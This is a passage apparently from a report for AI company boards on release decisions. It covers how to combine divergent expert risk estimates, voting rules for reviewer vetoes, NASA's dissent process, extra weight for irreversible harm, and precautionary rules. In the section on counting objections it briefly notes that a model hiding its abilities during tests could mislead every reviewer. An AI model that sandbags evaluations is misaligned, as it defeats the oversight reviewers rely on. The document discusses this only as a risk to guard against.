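To take the geometric mean of odds, the board converts each group's probability p to odds, o = p/(1 − p). It combines the two as √(o₁ × o₂) and converts the result back to a probability with p = o/(1 + o). The calmer group's 0.1% becomes odds of 0.0010, and the worried group's 5% becomes odds of 0.0526. The square root of their product is 0.00726, a probability of 0.72%. At that probability, the board now releases the model and expects to gain $0.56bn.

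The results differ because the geometric mean works with ratios, so 0.72% is about seven times the calmer group's figure and a seventh of the worried group's. An equally weighted linear average sets w at 50%. The geometric mean gives the same probability as setting w at 12.7%, so a board that adopts it treats the worried group as having about one chance in eight of being right, whether or not any director believes that. The methods still differ when the weights are unequal, since the linear average leads to refusal once the worried group's weight passes 18.4%, and the geometric mean only once it passes 58%.

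Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, prove that for any two estimates the linear average and the geometric mean fall on the same side of 50%. Committees that ask whether something is more likely than not will therefore rarely notice a difference between the two formulas. The formulas can give different answers at low thresholds, and a board worried about mass death has a very low one.

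### What speaks for each formula

Statisticians have debated these methods for decades. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveyed and classified the competing approaches.

The linear average is simple, and according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) it frequently beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit past data. As *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out, linear averages for separate dangers also add up to the average of the totals. Suppose the calmer group's 0.1% consists of 0.01% for cyberattacks and 0.09% for biological weapons, while the worried group's 5% consists of 4.9% and 0.1%. Adding the linear averages for each danger gives the board 2.55% again. Adding the geometric means gives 0.32%, less than half the 0.72% it got from the totals. A release team could therefore lower the geometric figure just by splitting the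 question into more parts.

The geometric mean handles new evidence more consistently than the linear average. Suppose both groups accept a test result that is three times as likely if the release would be harmless as if it would be harmful. With the geometric mean, the board gets 0.24% whether the experts update their estimates before the board combines them or the board updates the combined figure. With the linear average, it gets 0.88% in the first case and 0.86% in the second, a difference that would seldom change a decision.

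Forecasting tournaments offer a stronger argument for working with odds. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested an odds-based formula on predictions of geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it did better than several common methods. The formula also pushes the combined figure further from 50%, which statisticians call extremizing. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, explain that this helps because a weighted average does not pool the separate information that each forecaster holds. If two forecasters start at 50% and each reaches 80% on independent evidence, the right combined answer is 94%.

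Extremizing can go badly wrong with rare disasters. If the board pushes the geometric mean away from 50% by doubling its log odds, the combined estimate in the running example is 0.005%, about a twentieth of the calmer group's estimate. The correct procedure is to push away from the experts' starting estimate. When two groups share a starting estimate with odds o₀ and then see independent evidence, Tammet and colleagues' formula for the combined odds is o₁ × o₂/o₀. If both groups in the example started at 5%, the worried group's evidence has not changed its estimate, and the combined estimate is 0.1%. If both started at 0.1%, the same is true of the calmer group, and the combined estimate is 5%. The board's decision changes at a starting estimate of about 0.52%, so directors should ask each group what it estimated before it saw the tests.

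The linear average is correct in a different situation, where one of two views of the world is true and nobody knows which. The running example is such a case, and the expression 1.8 − 9.8w is a linear average converted into money. Tammet and colleagues find that the geometric mean is exactly right when, for instance, both experts start from even odds and overstate their evidence by the same factor of two, but nobody starts from even odds on a disaster that kills thousands. For release decisions, the linear average seems the better default, with weights that the directors choose openly.

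A serious weakness of the linear average, though, is that one expert can in effect exercise a veto by giving a high enough estimate. The average of ten estimates can't be lower than a tenth of the highest, so an expert who says 10% or more can hold it at or above break-even when the other nine say zero.

### When an average misleads

Experts who rely on the same evidence should not count separately. Suppose nine people read one test report and estimate the risk at 0.1%, while a tenth has seen different evidence and estimates it at 5%. The board releases the model if it averages over people, which gives 0.59%, but refuses if it averages over the two bodies of evidence, which gives 2.55%. A company could therefore lower the average over people by adding experts who give low estimates based on the same report. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops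 a method that accounts for such overlap and finds that the combined result is quite sensitive to it.

The experts may also be answering different questions. One may estimate the risk over the next year and another the risk over the model's whole life, or one may assume that the safeguards work. Even experts who agreed about a model's dangers would give very different estimates under OpenAI's two thresholds for harm, which are thousands of deaths in one document and more than 50 in another. Directors need to define the question before they average the estimates.

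A board also gets a different answer if it averages each step of the argument separately instead of averaging the groups' totals. In the breakdown used earlier, the worried group put the probabilities of ability, a serious attempt and failed safeguards at 50%, 50% and 20%, and the calmer group put them at 20%, 10% and 5%. The step averages are 35%, 30% and 12.5%, which multiply to 1.3%, about half the 2.55% average of the two totals. Averaging by step suits experts whose errors on one step are unrelated to their errors on the next. If one group is too pessimistic or too optimistic throughout, the board should average the totals.

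Averaging can't resolve a difference of values. An expert who differs from his colleagues only in tolerating less risk has no higher estimate of the danger than they do, but he may be tempted to report one. If a colleague says 0.1%, he can push the linear average over break-even by saying 1.9%, or the geometric mean by saying 9.3%. In a larger panel the median is harder to manipulate, because an exaggerated estimate counts no more than any other on the same side of the median.

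### How far apart real forecasts are

The fifty-fold gap in the running example is not extreme. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with records of accurate prediction) and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The institute and Rose Hadshar report that superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and experts at 12%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%.

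Neither later evidence nor discussion has resolved the disagreement about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and debate. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and that the discussion barely moved either side. The linear average of the two estimates is 10%, while averaging their odds geometrically gives 1.7%.

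The newest comparable study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed the institute's standing panel between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100bn of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, experts' answers depended on how fast AI improves:

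| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

So part of what looks like a dispute about danger may be a dispute about the pace of progress.

Another 2026 study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, produced much higher figures. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. Assuming companies and governments add no new protections, these experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, defined by a threshold such as a million deaths or $100bn in losses. They put dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5%. The institute's experts gave a major harm event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if one did,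 a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Together, these estimates imply only about a 15% chance of an event of any type by 2031, even with a far lower threshold for deaths.

The two studies differ in their participants and scenarios, and Saeri and colleagues also counted intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy. They also reported means, whereas the institute reported medians, and the choice of average alone can matter a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or similar disempowerment. A director who hears that "experts say 16%" should ask whether that is a mean or a median.

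Boards can sometimes adjust their weights when a forecasting question is resolved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. AI solved one in September 2026. If a board's worried experts had said 81% and its calmer ones 30%, the result should raise a weight w of 10% on the worried experts to about 23%, past the break-even weight of 18.4%. This calculation treats skill at forecasting mathematics as skill at forecasting harm, so a sensible board would move less.

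### Counting objections

Voting does not require reviewers to give numerical estimates. Suppose ten reviewers judge independently, and each objects to a safe model 5% of the time and to a dangerous one 50% of the time. If a single objection stops release, a safe model gets through only when all ten approve, which has probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The rule therefore blocks about 40% of safe models. A dangerous model gets through with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

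The table shows other voting rules. The average loss assumes that 20% of reviewed models are dangerous and uses the running example's costs of $1.8bn for a false alarm and $8bn for a miss. The last two columns assume that all reviewers share a single judgement in one case out of five.

| Objections that stop release | False alarms | Misses | Average loss per decision | False alarms with shared judgement | Misses with shared judgement |
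|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 0.1% | $579m | 33% | 10% |
| Two | 8.6% | 1.1% | $141m | 7.9% | 11% |
| Three | 1.2% | 5.5% | $104m | 1.9% | 14% |
| Six (a majority) | almost none | 62% | $997m | 1.0% | 60% |

Majority voting does badly here because the reviewers overlook danger half the time. A dangerous model draws five objections on average, so a rule that requires six to block it will usually let it through. Majority votes work well when each voter is right more often than not about both safe and dangerous models, and a board shouldn't assume that of reviewers looking for rare and hidden dangers.

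Compared with requiring two objections, a single veto stops about one more of every hundred dangerous models but blocks another 32 of every hundred safe ones. With these reviewers, that would be worthwhile only if severe harm cost about $1.45 trillion instead of $200 billion. Some directors may think it does, particularly if they put a high value on lives.

Shared judgement weakens the veto more than the other rules. The veto's main attraction is its 0.1% miss rate, which rises to 10% if the ten reviewers act as a single reviewer in just a fifth of cases. If they always do, every rule gives 5% false alarms and 50% misses. Reviewers who trained together or read the same summary will often agree for that reason, and a model that hides its abilities during tests could mislead all ten. The board can reduce the problem by giving reviewers different evidence and collecting their opinions before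 they talk to one another.

Reviewers who know that one objection blocks release may also stop voting honestly. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed this for juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others have voted guilty. Because those votes are evidence of guilt, a doubtful juror may vote guilty too. In the paper's model, unanimity can produce more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals.

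The same reasoning applies to release. A reviewer with doubts knows that his objection changes the outcome only if his nine colleagues all approve. If he began at 50%, his own doubt and nine approvals together put the chance that the model is dangerous at 3%, so he approves too. If everyone reasons this way, the directors may see ten approvals for a model that five people doubted. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends the theory to juries that can deliberate and can end in a mistrial. A release panel can likewise discuss its doubts and ask for more time. The 3% also assumes that the objector's evidence is no better than anyone else's. If he alone ran the alarming test, the nine approvals should do little to reduce his concern.

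### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror image

The opposite rule, which lets any one person go ahead, has a similar flaw. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who all want the common good and can each launch a project alone. Each estimates its value with random error, so the most optimistic estimate determines whether it is launched. If each has a probability p of mistaking a bad project for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people launches it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When a project's true value is one standard deviation of error below zero, a single person would launch it about 16% of the time, and a group of four about half the time. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 when many others could have done so and had not.

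Bostrom and colleagues also consider the reverse case, in which any one person can spoil a project, and call it formally equivalent, "with merely the sign reversed". The most pessimistic person then decides, so the group abandons too many good projects. The 40% false alarms under a single veto are an example. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share their information first, and that anyone who could act alone should ask what the project is probably worth given that everyone else has held back. Someone with a veto should likewise discount his own pessimism. If that is too much to expect, the group can take a majority vote, which came close to the best possible result in the paper's simulations with five people. The simulated errors were symmetric, unlike those of the ten reviewers.

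*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people go wrong less reliably when they consider why their choice matters. They still make many mistakes. If each person's impression is 75% accurate and good and bad projects are equally likely, the essay's formulas imply that a very large group would launch a bad project about 42% of the time and miss a good one 19% of the time. Fifteen people taking a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

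Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that institutions such as treaties and drug trials usually keep the problem under control. He expects it to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* draws on a point Bostrom and colleagues concede, that much progress came from mavericks whom a majority would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures may have held most mavericks back.

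These decision models assume that people report what they believe. An employee who objects to a launch may be risking a career, so a company may hear too few objections even where each one has the power of a veto. Thiokol's engineers did object to launching Challenger, but their managers overruled them.

### Dissent without a veto at NASA

NASA had this problem again in 2003, when foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch and the crew of seven died on re-entry. While the shuttle was in orbit, the engineer Rodney Rocha tried to get images of the damage. A case study by NASA (2013) describes emails that managers did not answer, heated arguments that led to no action and confusion about who owned the issue. The accident board wanted an independent technical authority with complete control over specifications and waivers. In its response, NASA acknowledged the finding that its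 safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence. NASA later placed the new authority within its existing engineering organisations.

NASA also created a formal route for dissent. Its *Dissenting Opinion Process* requires that the disagreement have a sound rationale, that the dissenter think it important enough for higher management to review, and that the dissenter ask for the process. "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" doesn't qualify. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, a dissent can concern the success of a mission as well as its safety. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) describes the current version, in which separate authorities for engineering, safety and health guide a dissent upward, if necessary as far as the head of the agency. The dissenter gets a decision from someone more senior but has no veto.

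The best-known test came in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. They accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The mission succeeded. Its success doesn't show that Griffin was right, since most launches with a small chance of disaster succeed. But unlike Rocha's objection, theirs reached the person who could act on it, with reasons and before the launch.

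NASA's wider record on dissent is mixed. The agency says that dissents have led to numerous changes, but it has not published a count of how many succeeded or how many people kept quiet. In 2005 SpaceRef published observations by members of the group that oversaw the shuttle's return to flight, who had repeatedly seen weak rigour and poor handling of risk at NASA. The agency chose to improve the dissent process in an internal review, *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), so managers evidently still saw faults in it. In *Dissenting Opinions*, NASA's safety office urges project managers to seek out dissent instead of waiting for it.

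An AI company could give one objection the same limited power. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto, but a rule could require that any reviewer's written objection go to the board before release, with a written answer. With the ten independent reviewers, this rule would send the board 99.9% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. If each extra review cost $10m, the average cost would be about $5m per decision, compared with the $579m lost under a veto. The directors would still need to judge the objection correctly and have enough time to do so before launch.

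## Giving irreversible harm extra weight

The running example values severe harm at $200bn, the same as a failed investment of that size. Many people would want a board to have a stronger reason for risking thousands of deaths than for risking a sum of money, because deaths are irreversible. A board can act on that view by multiplying irreversible harm by some factor before comparing it with the benefits of release.

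### What makes a harm irreversible

Irreversible harm is harm that people cannot undo, or could undo only at a prohibitive cost. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a literal sense, since nobody gets back an afternoon spent playing tennis. He treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on the cost of restoration. People can regrow some forests, for example, but at great expense. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that a repair may fall short, and that outsiders may never know whether it did.

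Irreversibility and severity are separate properties of a harm. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but too minor to need a special principle, while a financial crash that costs $200bn is severe even if the economy recovers within a few years. Sunstein describes one reading in which permanence only amplifies a harm that is already serious. American courts take a similar view when someone asks for a temporary order to stop a project. The applicant has to show that the harm would be both irreparable and more than trivial.

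Sunstein finds two separate ideas behind the special concern about permanent losses. Economists care about flexibility. A permanent loss removes choices people might want once they know more, so it is worth paying a premium to avoid one. The value of waiting for information rests on the same idea. Environmental ethicists care about losses that differ in kind from money, such as the extinction of a species. A premium is easy to turn into a multiplier, but the ethicists' idea doesn't yield a number, and a director who holds it may reasonably feel that multiplying $200bn by anything misses the point.

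Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm that people feel at once meets this criterion even if they could later repair it. OpenAI made AI self-improvement a tracked category partly because a runaway acceleration in AI research might be impossible to remedy. But the framework doesn't give permanent harms any extra weight once OpenAI is tracking them. These rules may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was under way.

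A release can be irreversible too. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and no one can recall the copies. If it keeps the weights and lets customers use the model on its own computers, it can withdraw access later. Withdrawal limits future harm but doesn't undo harm already done, so a board that treats hosted access as reversible may overlook irreversible harm. For example, someone who has used the model to design a pathogen still has the design after losing access.

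### The factor k

In the running example, release was worth 2 − 200p billion dollars, where p is the probability of severe harm. Multiplying the harm by k > 1 lowers this to 2 − 200kp, so the break-even probability falls from 1% to 1%/k. The break-even value of w, the weight on the worried group, also falls.

| k | Severe harm counts as | Break-even probability | Board releases if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
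| 1 | $200bn | 1% | 18.4% |
| 2 | $400bn | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| 5 | $1 trillion | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 10 | $2 trillion | 0.1% | 0% |
| 20 | $4 trillion | 0.05% | never releases |

At k = 5, the calmer group's estimate of 0.1% still passes, but the directors must be about 98% sure that this group is right before releasing the model. A board that releases only if it is 95% sure the model is safe acts as if k were about 2.9, even if it has never discussed irreversibility.

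At k = 10, the break-even probability equals the calmer group's own estimate. Above that, the board refuses whichever group is right, so finding out which one is right wouldn't change its decision. At k = 20, even the calmer group's estimate is twice the break-even probability, so the directors could cancel the hearing unless it might produce evidence that at least halved that estimate. A director may propose a large k to take the worried experts seriously, but the board then has no use for either group's testimony.

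The factor is also expensive if it is wrong. Suppose w is 10%, so the average estimate is 0.59%. If the full cost of severe harm is $200bn, a board that uses k = 5 refuses and forgoes an expected $0.82bn. If it is $1 trillion, the same refusal avoids an expected loss of $3.9bn. Choosing k therefore means estimating how far the original figure understates the harm, and the directors should be able to say what that figure leaves out.

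### Errors that teach nothing

One argument for extra weight is that a board can learn from most of its mistakes, but can't rely on learning that way from a disaster that kills thousands of people. If a model gives bad legal advice, customers complain, engineers fix it and the next model is better. OpenAI acknowledges the limits of this approach in a footnote, which describes past releases as an important source of information about existing risks but adds that new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards before any such harm has occurred.

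This is a good reason to take precautions early, but a weaker reason to multiply the harm, because the estimate of the harm may already include its permanence. Suppose an attack does damage worth $10bn a year. If people can repair it after a year, the loss is about $10bn. If they can never repair it, and the board discounts future losses at 5% a year, the loss is $10bn/0.05, or $200bn, which is 20 times as large. A board that then multiplies the $200bn by k = 20 because the damage is permanent counts permanence twice.

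Deaths raise the same difficulty. At $10m per life, a round figure close to those that American regulators use, 20,000 deaths come to $200bn. Regulators base such figures on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. Those people know that death is permanent, so the figures should already reflect that. Economists have had a similar argument about option value, the premium for keeping choices open. Sunstein cites A. Myrick Freeman, who argued that option value was only the difference between two ways of calculating the same value.

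The directors can avoid double counting by asking what the $200bn covers. If it includes only damaged property and lost output, they have good reason to raise it substantially. If it already includes deaths, lasting illness and the cost to later generations, they need another reason to set k above 1. The learning argument might provide one, since the information gained from an irreparable error comes too late to be useful. But the information from a repairable error is worth something like the cost of the next mistake it prevents, which would rarely justify multiplying a $200bn loss by five.

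### Risks that add up

A risk that seems tolerable for one release may be too high to accept repeatedly. If each release carries an independent 1% chance of severe harm, the chance of at least one such event in 20 releases is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. That chance is 2% using the calmer group's estimate of 0.1% per release, and 64% using the worried group's estimate of 5%. This accumulated risk matters more as releases become more frequent, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could develop and release better models more often than ever.

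The accumulation of risk over a series of releases does not by itself justify a k above 1. Twenty releases bring $40bn, and at 1% each they carry an expected harm of 20 × 1% × $200bn, which is also $40bn, so the series breaks even if a single release does. Some directors will respond to accumulation by applying the 1% limit to the whole series. Each release then has to stay below about 0.05%, which is the same as setting k at 20, but this compares the danger of 20 releases with the benefit of one.

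It does give a reason if a disaster would end the series. Suppose severe harm from the first release also meant losing the other 19 releases, worth $38bn to the company and its customers. The loss is then $238bn instead of $200bn, so k is about 1.2 and the break-even probability is 0.84%. The adjustment is small because the lost releases are worth much less than the harm. It would be enormous for a disaster that ended civilisation, because all future benefits would be lost too.

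The 18% also assumes that the releases are independent. But if the 1% is an average of two groups' estimates, with w at 18.4%, the same group will be right about every release, and the chance of at least one severe harm in 20 releases falls to about 13%. The expected number of severe harms is unchanged, but they are more likely to come in clusters if the worried group is right.

The cumulative risk is still a useful check on the directors' values. Someone who would accept a 1% risk of severe harm once for $2bn, but is horrified by an 18% risk over 20 releases for $40bn, probably doesn't believe that severe harm is only as bad as losing $200bn. The right response is to raise the $200bn figure openly for every release, including the first.

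### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

The running example's definition of severe harm has no upper limit and covers both thousands of deaths and billions. The $200bn figure is near the bottom of that range, so a board that uses it for every severe outcome leaves out the worst cases. How much this matters depends on how quickly the probability falls as disasters get larger.

Suppose each tenfold increase in the loss is a twentieth as likely. A 1% chance of losing $200bn contributes $2bn to the expected harm, a 0.05% chance of losing $2 trillion contributes $1bn, and the next two steps contribute $0.5bn and $0.25bn. The total approaches $4bn, so the larger disasters justify a k of about 2. If each tenfold increase is instead a fifth as likely, the contributions double at each step, from $2bn to $4bn, $8bn and $16bn, and the total grows without limit. Stopping at $200 trillion, more than a year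 of the world's output, gives a k of 15. A distribution in which extreme outcomes become rarer this slowly has a fat tail.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that people should expect fat tails when they know little about a possible catastrophe. They have plenty of evidence about ordinary outcomes but very little about extreme ones, so even someone who learns correctly from the evidence has to leave a good deal of probability at the extremes. From 22 studies of how much warming would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide, he estimated a roughly 5% chance of an eventual rise of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures unbelievably crude. He then assumed that an extra unit of consumption becomes enormously valuable as people approach having nothing. Under that assumption, a fat enough tail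 makes the expected value of a little extra safety infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to put a value on the survival of civilisation, and the recommended policy then depended heavily on that value.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the economist Nordhaus (2010) found the assumptions too strong. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, he wrote, humanity should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it will hit. He also showed that an upper limit on the uncertain quantity removes the infinity, and estimated from 400,000 years of ice-core data that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C. In figures for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, economic collapses were fairly common, but their frequency fell too quickly with size to produce the theorem's result unless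 people were much more averse to risk than economists normally observe.

Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), where he wrote that he cared more about the underlying ideas than the particular mathematics. Even if warming has some large upper limit, he argued, the possible loss is limited only by a larger number, such as the value of civilisation. He also observed that Nordhaus's own climate models use the kind of utility function that Nordhaus was criticising.

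A board can accept Nordhaus's argument that expected harm need not be infinite and still share Weitzman's doubt about how likely extreme disasters are. Nordhaus bases his limits on long records, which don't exist for AI. OpenAI described Astra in September 2026 as the first model it had designated Critical, so its earlier releases provide little evidence of what such a model could lead to. Directors can still use a test that Nordhaus explains with earthquakes. A planner works out how far from a fault people should build, considering only earthquakes likely to happen once a century, then repeats the calculation with rarer and rarer ones included. If the recommended distance stops changing much, the planner can stop. A board can have its experts add progressively rarer disasters to the expected harm in the same way. If the total settles at twice the original figure, k is 2. If it keeps growing,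 the experts don't have a figure to give, and the directors need to know that before they vote.

Nordhaus also argues that a disaster no available policy can prevent should not affect the choice of policy, however bad it would be. So k should include only the part of the tail that refusal would remove.

### When tiny probabilities take over

A large enough loss can outweigh everything else the board knows, even if it is very unlikely. At $10m per life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, so a one-in-40-million chance of that outcome would cancel the $2bn benefit of the release. The decision would then depend on what is more or less a guess, because no test could distinguish one in 40 million from one in 400 million, and experts have no reliable way of estimating the difference.

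The same reasoning works in the other direction. Someone could claim that the model has a one-in-40-million chance of preventing a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, and the directors would have no better way to check that claim. When both sides can make such claims, the calculation favors whichever side imagines the more extreme scenario.

A board could ignore every probability below some floor, such as one in a million. But a release team could then divide one danger into many small ones, each below the floor, and the board would overlook the total. The board could also cap the loss, as Nordhaus suggests when he treats near-zero consumption as extremely bad instead of infinitely bad. Any cap is arbitrary, and a low one understates the outcomes that worry people most. The causal-pathway test helps with both problems because it requires an expert to explain how the harm would happen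 before the board counts the expert's probability. It works better as a filter than as a measure, since an expert may describe a sound pathway and still not know whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a million.

### What the board loses for good by holding back

Refusing to release a model can also do permanent harm. If the model would have helped researchers develop a treatment a year earlier, the deaths of patients during that year are as irreversible as deaths caused by misuse. If Astra could have found a flaw in a hospital's software and nobody else found it in time, the hospital can't make the records that thieves copied private again. Sunstein argues similarly about climate policy that money spent on cutting emissions can't be spent again, and that using less fossil fuel may mean using more nuclear power, which carries irreversible risks of its own. He therefore thinks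 the decision depends on how likely and how large the losses are on every side.

A consistent board would apply k to permanent losses from refusing the release as well as from allowing it. If s is the share of the release's benefit that refusal would permanently forfeit, the break-even probability is 1% × [s + (1 − s)/k]. When s is zero, this is 1%/k, as before. When s is one half and k is 20, the break-even probability rises from 0.05% to 0.525%, and the board releases the model if w is below about 8.7%.

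Increasing k further hardly changes the result, because the break-even probability cannot fall below s × 1%. If more than a tenth of the benefit is irreversible, the calmer group's estimate of 0.1% is below the break-even probability at any k, so the board again has a reason to find out which group is right. The earlier rule made evidence irrelevant only because it counted permanent losses on one side.

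The size of s is a factual question that a board can investigate, and release teams will tend to exaggerate it. Refusing release often only delays a benefit, because a safer version may follow in a few months. An unfixed flaw does harm only if somebody exploits it, and the company may be able to help defenders find it without a general release. For a model used mainly to write marketing copy, s is close to zero, but it could be large for one that doctors or defenders urgently need.

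Some directors will still want to give more weight to people their product kills than to people it might have saved. That view is morally defensible, and most legal systems hold companies responsible for the harm they cause far more often than for the good they fail to do. But it is a view about responsibility rather than irreversibility, since it would apply equally to harm the company could repair. A director who holds it should argue for it on those grounds, so that colleagues can disagree with it directly.

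### Borrowing a number from other industries

Other industries have put numbers on the risks they will accept. Ziosi and colleagues report that American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, a British operator must keep reducing the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. This rule, which dates from a 1949 court case about a coal mine, works like a k above 1, although neither the courts nor the regulators have agreed on a value for k.

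AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy for risk, because it leaves out factors such as who is trying to cause harm. OpenAI's definition of severe harm specifies how bad an outcome has to be, but a risk tolerance also needs a probability.

A board that will accept a probability t of severe harm from one release has set k at 1%/t. A tolerance of 0.5% gives k = 2, one in 10,000 gives k = 100, and one in a million gives k = 10,000. If the limit covers a year and the company makes four releases, each gets a quarter of it. A yearly limit of one in 10,000 would then leave 0.0025% per release, or k = 400, and the calmer group's estimate would be 40 times the per-release limit.

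The same numerical limit can allow different amounts of harm depending on its unit. At one in a billion per flight-hour, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year can expect one such failure every 20 years. At one in a billion per conversation, a chatbot that had a billion conversations a day would cause an average of one severe harm a day. The harms also differ in size. A plane crash kills hundreds and the nuclear limits concern the risk of a single death, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people. A board that used the nuclear figure without adjusting it would therefore be more lenient than the nuclear industry, even at k = 100.

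Aircraft and reactor designers can use such strict limits because they can estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. No one can yet do that for a model's misuse, so under a limit of one in a million the board would refuse every release and learn very little. A fixed tolerance also does not vary with what the release is worth. At t = 0.5%, the implied k is 8 for a release worth $8bn and 2 for one worth $2bn. A fixed tolerance suits a director who thinks no benefit could justify more than a certain risk to the public, but a director who thinks benefits should count at every level of risk would do better to fix k.

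Ziosi and colleagues doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits decisions this uncertain, and one alternative they describe is to test each option against many assumptions. A board can do this with k by dividing the break-even probability of 1% by its own average estimate, which gives the k at which its decision changes. With w at 10%, the average is 0.59% and the decision changes at k = 1.7, so almost any allowance for irreversibility means refusal. With w at 1%, the average is 0.149% and the decision changes at k = 6.7. Two directors who prefer k = 2 and k = 5 would then both release the model, so they don't need to agree on k.

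## Precautionary rules that act on the worst credible estimate

Most of the calculations so far have needed a value for w, the weight the board gives to the more worried experts. Some directors will object that they have no basis for choosing 10% over 30%. Precautionary rules let a board decide without choosing a weight. These rules restrict an activity because of a credible but unproven threat of serious harm. Under the strictest kind, the board acts on the most alarming estimate it considers credible.

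### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle became prominent in environmental policy, partly because governments had often ignored early warnings for lack of proof. By the time scientists had established that asbestos caused lung disease, for example, it was often too late to prevent the damage. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

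The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts this with a stronger version that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They held that people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if some of the causal links are unproven. They did not require the threat to be serious or the precaution to be cost-effective. They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, and a board can adopt that rule without the rest.

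Suppose a filter would cost $50m and halve the probability of severe harm in the running example. It would prevent $100m of expected harm if the calmer group is right and $5bn if the worried group is. Under the weak version, the release team can't delay the filter until the experts agree, because the filter is worth its cost on either estimate. But the weak version doesn't settle whether to release the model once the filter is in place. Under the strong version, the board would have to take precautions against any plausible threat to health, however small the harm and however expensive the precaution.

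Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls the weak version of the precautionary principle unobjectionable, since people who buy smoke alarms already follow it. Others call it trivial for the same reason. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, answers that it still rules out decision procedures that stall when the science is uncertain. A board that won't discuss safeguards until there is an agreed probability is using such a procedure.

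### Choosing without an agreed probability

The rule people most often associate with precaution is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Directors who apply its simplest form ignore how likely each outcome is. The worst outcome of release is a net loss of $198bn, so they would refuse to release the model even if the chance of severe harm were one in a billion.

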